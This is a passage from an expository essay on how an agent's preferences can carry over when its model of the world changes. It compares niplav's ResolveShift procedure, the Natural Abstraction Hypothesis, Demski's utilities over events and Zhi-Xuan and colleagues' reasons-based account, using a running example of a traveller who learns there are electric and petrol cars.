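The later part of *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proposes a procedure for this kind of change. niplav is also interested in less tidy cases, such as a person who values the continuation of their own life and then reads Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Its thought experiments about teleportation and about people who split in two may convince this person that there is no single fixed self to continue. They will probably still care about their survival and try to transfer that value to their new view of the world.

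The procedure, called ResolveShift, represents preferences as arrows between options. Each arrow has a weight for the strength of the preference. The agent, or somebody else, specifies how far each old option A has turned out to be each new option a, as a share c(A, a) between 0 and 1. If the shares of an old option add up to 1, it has carried over completely. If they add up to less, the old concept was partly confused, and if they are all zero, as for ghosts, there was no such thing. The weight of a new arrow from a to b is

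w′(a, b) = Σ c(A, a)·c(B, b)·w(A, B),

where the sum runs over all the old arrows from A to B.

In niplav's example, an agent prefers land animals to air animals and air animals to water animals, then learns to classify animals as mammals, birds, insects and fish. Land animals are half mammals and half insects, while the other two groups each include a few mammals. The new arrows form a loop among three of the new kinds, which violates transitivity, so a second step removes such inconsistencies. One method for this step is HodgeRank, which gives each option a number so that the differences between the numbers best fit the weights by least squares. This removes the loop because no set of numbers can reproduce one.

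We can try this on the two kinds of car. Suppose the train originally had a utility of 1, the car 0.75 and walking 0. The table shows the results of the procedure, rescaled so that the train is still at 1 and walking at 0:

| Option | Before the change | Half of "car" is electric | Four fifths of "car" is electric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Electric car | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Petrol car | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
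| Walking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal shares, the procedure makes the two kinds of car equally good, which is reasonable, but it also lowers the value of both. The agent used to prefer a guaranteed car to a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the train and a 30 percent chance of walking. It now prefers the gamble, although it has learned nothing relevant to this choice. With unequal shares, the electric car gets the higher value only because it makes up more of the old category. If the car's original value had been 0.25 instead of 0.75, the petrol car would have got the higher value. The arithmetic produces these effects regardless of what the agent wants.

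niplav acknowledges several other limits. Someone has to supply the shares, whereas de Blanc's program works out the match for itself from how the two models behave. With HodgeRank, the result can also depend on when the agent removes inconsistencies. In one case, an agent that does so after each of two changes of model ends up with a slight preference between two options, while one that waits until the end is indifferent. And weighted arrows can't represent every pattern of preferences over lotteries, including the common choices in the Allais paradox. On the other hand, ResolveShift is fast, and its options can be whole sequences of events, so an agent can prefer a good state early to the same state late. niplav presents the idea as speculative and later wanted to rewrite this part of the work to make it more general.

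### Values without natural boundaries

The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis does not cover preferences. Mediation and redundancy are conditions on probabilities, so two agents with opposite desires can share every natural latent. The conditions also don't specify what an agent can do or how strongly it wants anything. Wentworth's theorems are about concepts, so this omission is not a fault in them, but it makes the hypothesis a weak basis for a theory of preferences.

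Another objection is that many things people value may not be natural abstractions. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for returning to gases, dogs, coins and trees and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, even though debates about human values are largely about concepts like these. It proposes working through a range of test cases, from the category of balls to monogamy and consciousness.

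One reader of the proposal worried that rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats, which have little in common physically, are united only by the fact that one person can sit on each. That would make "chair" a category that comes from a human purpose. Another reader pointed out that words like "pest" and "contamination" contain a judgement. To decide whether an animal is a pest, one has to know what somebody dislikes about it, so an account of preferences can't take "pest" from a list drawn up without reference to preferences.

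An early reader of Wentworth's work made a similar point about justice. A concept can be a natural abstraction only if it depends mainly on the thing it describes, which is plausible for trees. But human ideas of justice probably also depend on innate social instincts, which are complicated and heavily shaped by accidents of evolution. There may be related natural concepts, perhaps from game theory, but they needn't match what people mean by "justice".

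The reader also suggested a partial answer, which Wentworth agreed with. If enough influential agents use an unnatural concept, it becomes natural because others need it to predict what happens around them. For example, people who live in a country with courts have good reason to learn what its judges consider just. However, this only makes the judges' concept natural. A reformer who thinks the courts are unjust values something else, and too few others may share that concept for it to become natural in the same way.

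The reader also worried about limited memory. A summary that keeps everything relevant doesn't depend on anybody's goals, but if it is too long to remember, the agent has to leave something out, and what is best to leave out depends on what the agent wants. A cyclist and a historian with room for ten facts about a town will remember different ones. Wentworth replied that an agent can refer to a summary without storing it. For instance, nobody could memorise the genetic sequences that trees share, but people can recognise that there is such a pattern, talk about it and learn more about it. This is a good answer to the question of what a value refers to, but it is less helpful when the agent has to choose between options, since it can use only the facts it has remembered.

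### Whether a theory of abstraction has to come first

In their 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner agreed with Wentworth that abstraction seems important for a theory of values, but weren't sure that a theory of abstraction was necessary, or even a good place to start. They compared it with measure theory, the branch of mathematics that gives probability its modern foundations. Much useful probability theory doesn't need measure theory, and mathematicians had been calculating odds for nearly three centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov supplied those foundations in 1933. Yet the same reasoning could be used to argue that nobody should work on probability until measure theory is complete. The reviewers said the analogy was too loose to refute Wentworth's argument, but it made them cautious.

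Wentworth answered that he didn't expect the need for the theory to be clear to outsiders yet. He thought people would see why it matters only after spending a long time failing to solve problems about agents and repeatedly running into the lack of a good model of abstraction. That may describe his own experience accurately, but someone who hasn't tried to solve these problems has little reason to agree. The history of theories of choice supports the reviewers to some extent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved their theorem without any account of where outcomes come from, and economists have used it ever since. But the theorem doesn't help the agent that has discovered two kinds of car.

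### Utilities for events

An alternative is to drop the fixed outcome set. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) argues against what he calls "reductive utility", the view that a rational agent has a utility function over complete physical descriptions of the universe, which a computer could calculate for any such description. If the agent cares about beauty, the function would have to contain a complete procedure for detecting beauty in arrangements of particles.

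Demski prefers a framework by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It gives probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "I take a car to work", and doesn't require complete worlds. Tables and quarks have the same standing, because the agent infers both from experience. An event can always be divided further, and there may be no most detailed description at which the division stops. The utilities do have to be consistent with one another. If A and B can't both happen, then

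U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

This rule limits the preferences of the agent that has learned about electric and petrol cars. If it keeps its old value for "car", that value must be an average of the values of the two kinds, so they can't both be better than the train or both be worse than walking. This reduces the 12 orders that keep the train above walking to 8. If "car" was worth 0.75 and both kinds are equally likely, their values must add up to 1.5, and 6 orders remain. The rule also excludes the result of niplav's procedure with equal shares, since two cars worth 0.67 each don't average 0.75. But it doesn't determine which car the agent should prefer, or whether either is better than the train.

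Demski's other argument concerns preferences that no computer could evaluate on complete worlds. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button and loses 10 if it never does. To evaluate a world in which the agent never presses the button, a program would have to check infinitely many days. An agent that assigns utilities to events needs only a probability that it will eventually press the button. Suppose it starts with a 50 percent chance that it never will, and spreads the other 50 percent over the days on which it might first press the button, with 25 percent on the first day and half as much on each later day as on the day before. Its expected utility is then 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without pressing and about −7.8 after three. The agent can calculate these numbers easily, and they give it a good reason to press the button at once.

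Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of rational agents, reviewed the proposal and thought it gave "only some hint of a solution at best" to the problem of ontology change. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events, and how observations change the utilities of those events. Kosoy also doubted that the button example generalises. If somebody runs a randomly chosen computer program and presses the button only if it halts, no algorithm can calculate the probability that the button will ever be pressed, so the agent can't calculate its expected utility.

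Kosoy would keep utility functions but define them over the high-level things an agent cares about. Learning physics would give the agent a more detailed model of how these things behave, but its utility function would still be about the same things. Demski answered that people don't stick to one set of high-level things. Someone may think partly like an economist, for whom only individuals' pleasure counts, and partly like a hippie, for whom people and places have good or bad energy. Combining these values takes philosophical work that may never be finished. Kosoy saw no reason why a mathematical theory of rationality should reconcile these two ways of thinking, and suggested treating people's values as changing over time in ways an observer has to learn.

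Demski's account, in which events can always be divided further, fits the car example better than a fixed set of outcomes does, because the agent can add a distinction without starting again. But Kosoy's complaint about the missing language seems justified. The framework allows any events, including very strange ones, so the agent still needs a way to decide which to consider. Natural latents might supply some of the events to consider, which would make them complementary to Demski's framework.

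### Reasons before preferences

Demski still treats utilities as the starting point. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. It calls preference a "thin" concept because, in the theory of choice, a preference only orders two options and doesn't include why one is better. Someone who knows only the ordering can't tell how to extend it to new options, which is what the agent with two kinds of car needs to know.

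"Thick" concepts such as health, humour and helpfulness both describe a thing and evaluate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options separately by each concept that matters to them. They then weigh these evaluations against one another as far as they can, and the weighing may depend on the context. Finally, they choose an action using the resulting ranking, even if it has gaps.

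Suppose the traveller ranked the train above the car because it is cleaner, and the car above walking because it is faster. When they learn that there are two kinds of car, they can use these reasons to evaluate each one. Both are faster than walking, and the electric car is cleaner than the petrol car. If they preferred the train only because it is cleaner, and otherwise found cars more convenient, they may now rank the electric car first. It would then be a mistake to keep both cars between the train and walking, but the original ranking of three options doesn't contain enough information to show this.

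The weighing may not produce a complete ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, which makes one option better or the two equal. They cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. Wentworth also accepts that human values probably leave some options unranked, but notes that even an incomplete ranking has to be about latent variables, so the pointers problem remains.

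*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from biology. It argues that an organism's values come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times, respond to different aspects of a situation and become active in different contexts, and infers that no single utility function could combine them. This does not follow, because a function with context as an input could in principle combine any number of mechanisms, as long as they led to consistent choices. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that any such function would be extremely complicated.

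Starting from reasons also has drawbacks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give no general rule for weighing one value against another, and they warn that evaluative concepts are not simply observable features of things. To judge whether a research paper is novel, for example, one has to compare it with everything already known in its field. An observer who wants to predict the traveller's choices therefore has to learn how the traveller applies each concept, which may be harder than learning how they rank a few ways of getting to work.

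The concepts behind a preference can also divide, as "car" did. The traveller may discover that "clean" covers both producing no fumes in the street and adding little carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. An electric car charged from a coal-fired power station does well on the first and much less well on the second. If the traveller had never distinguished the two, they can't work out from their old reason for preferring clean transport how much each should count.
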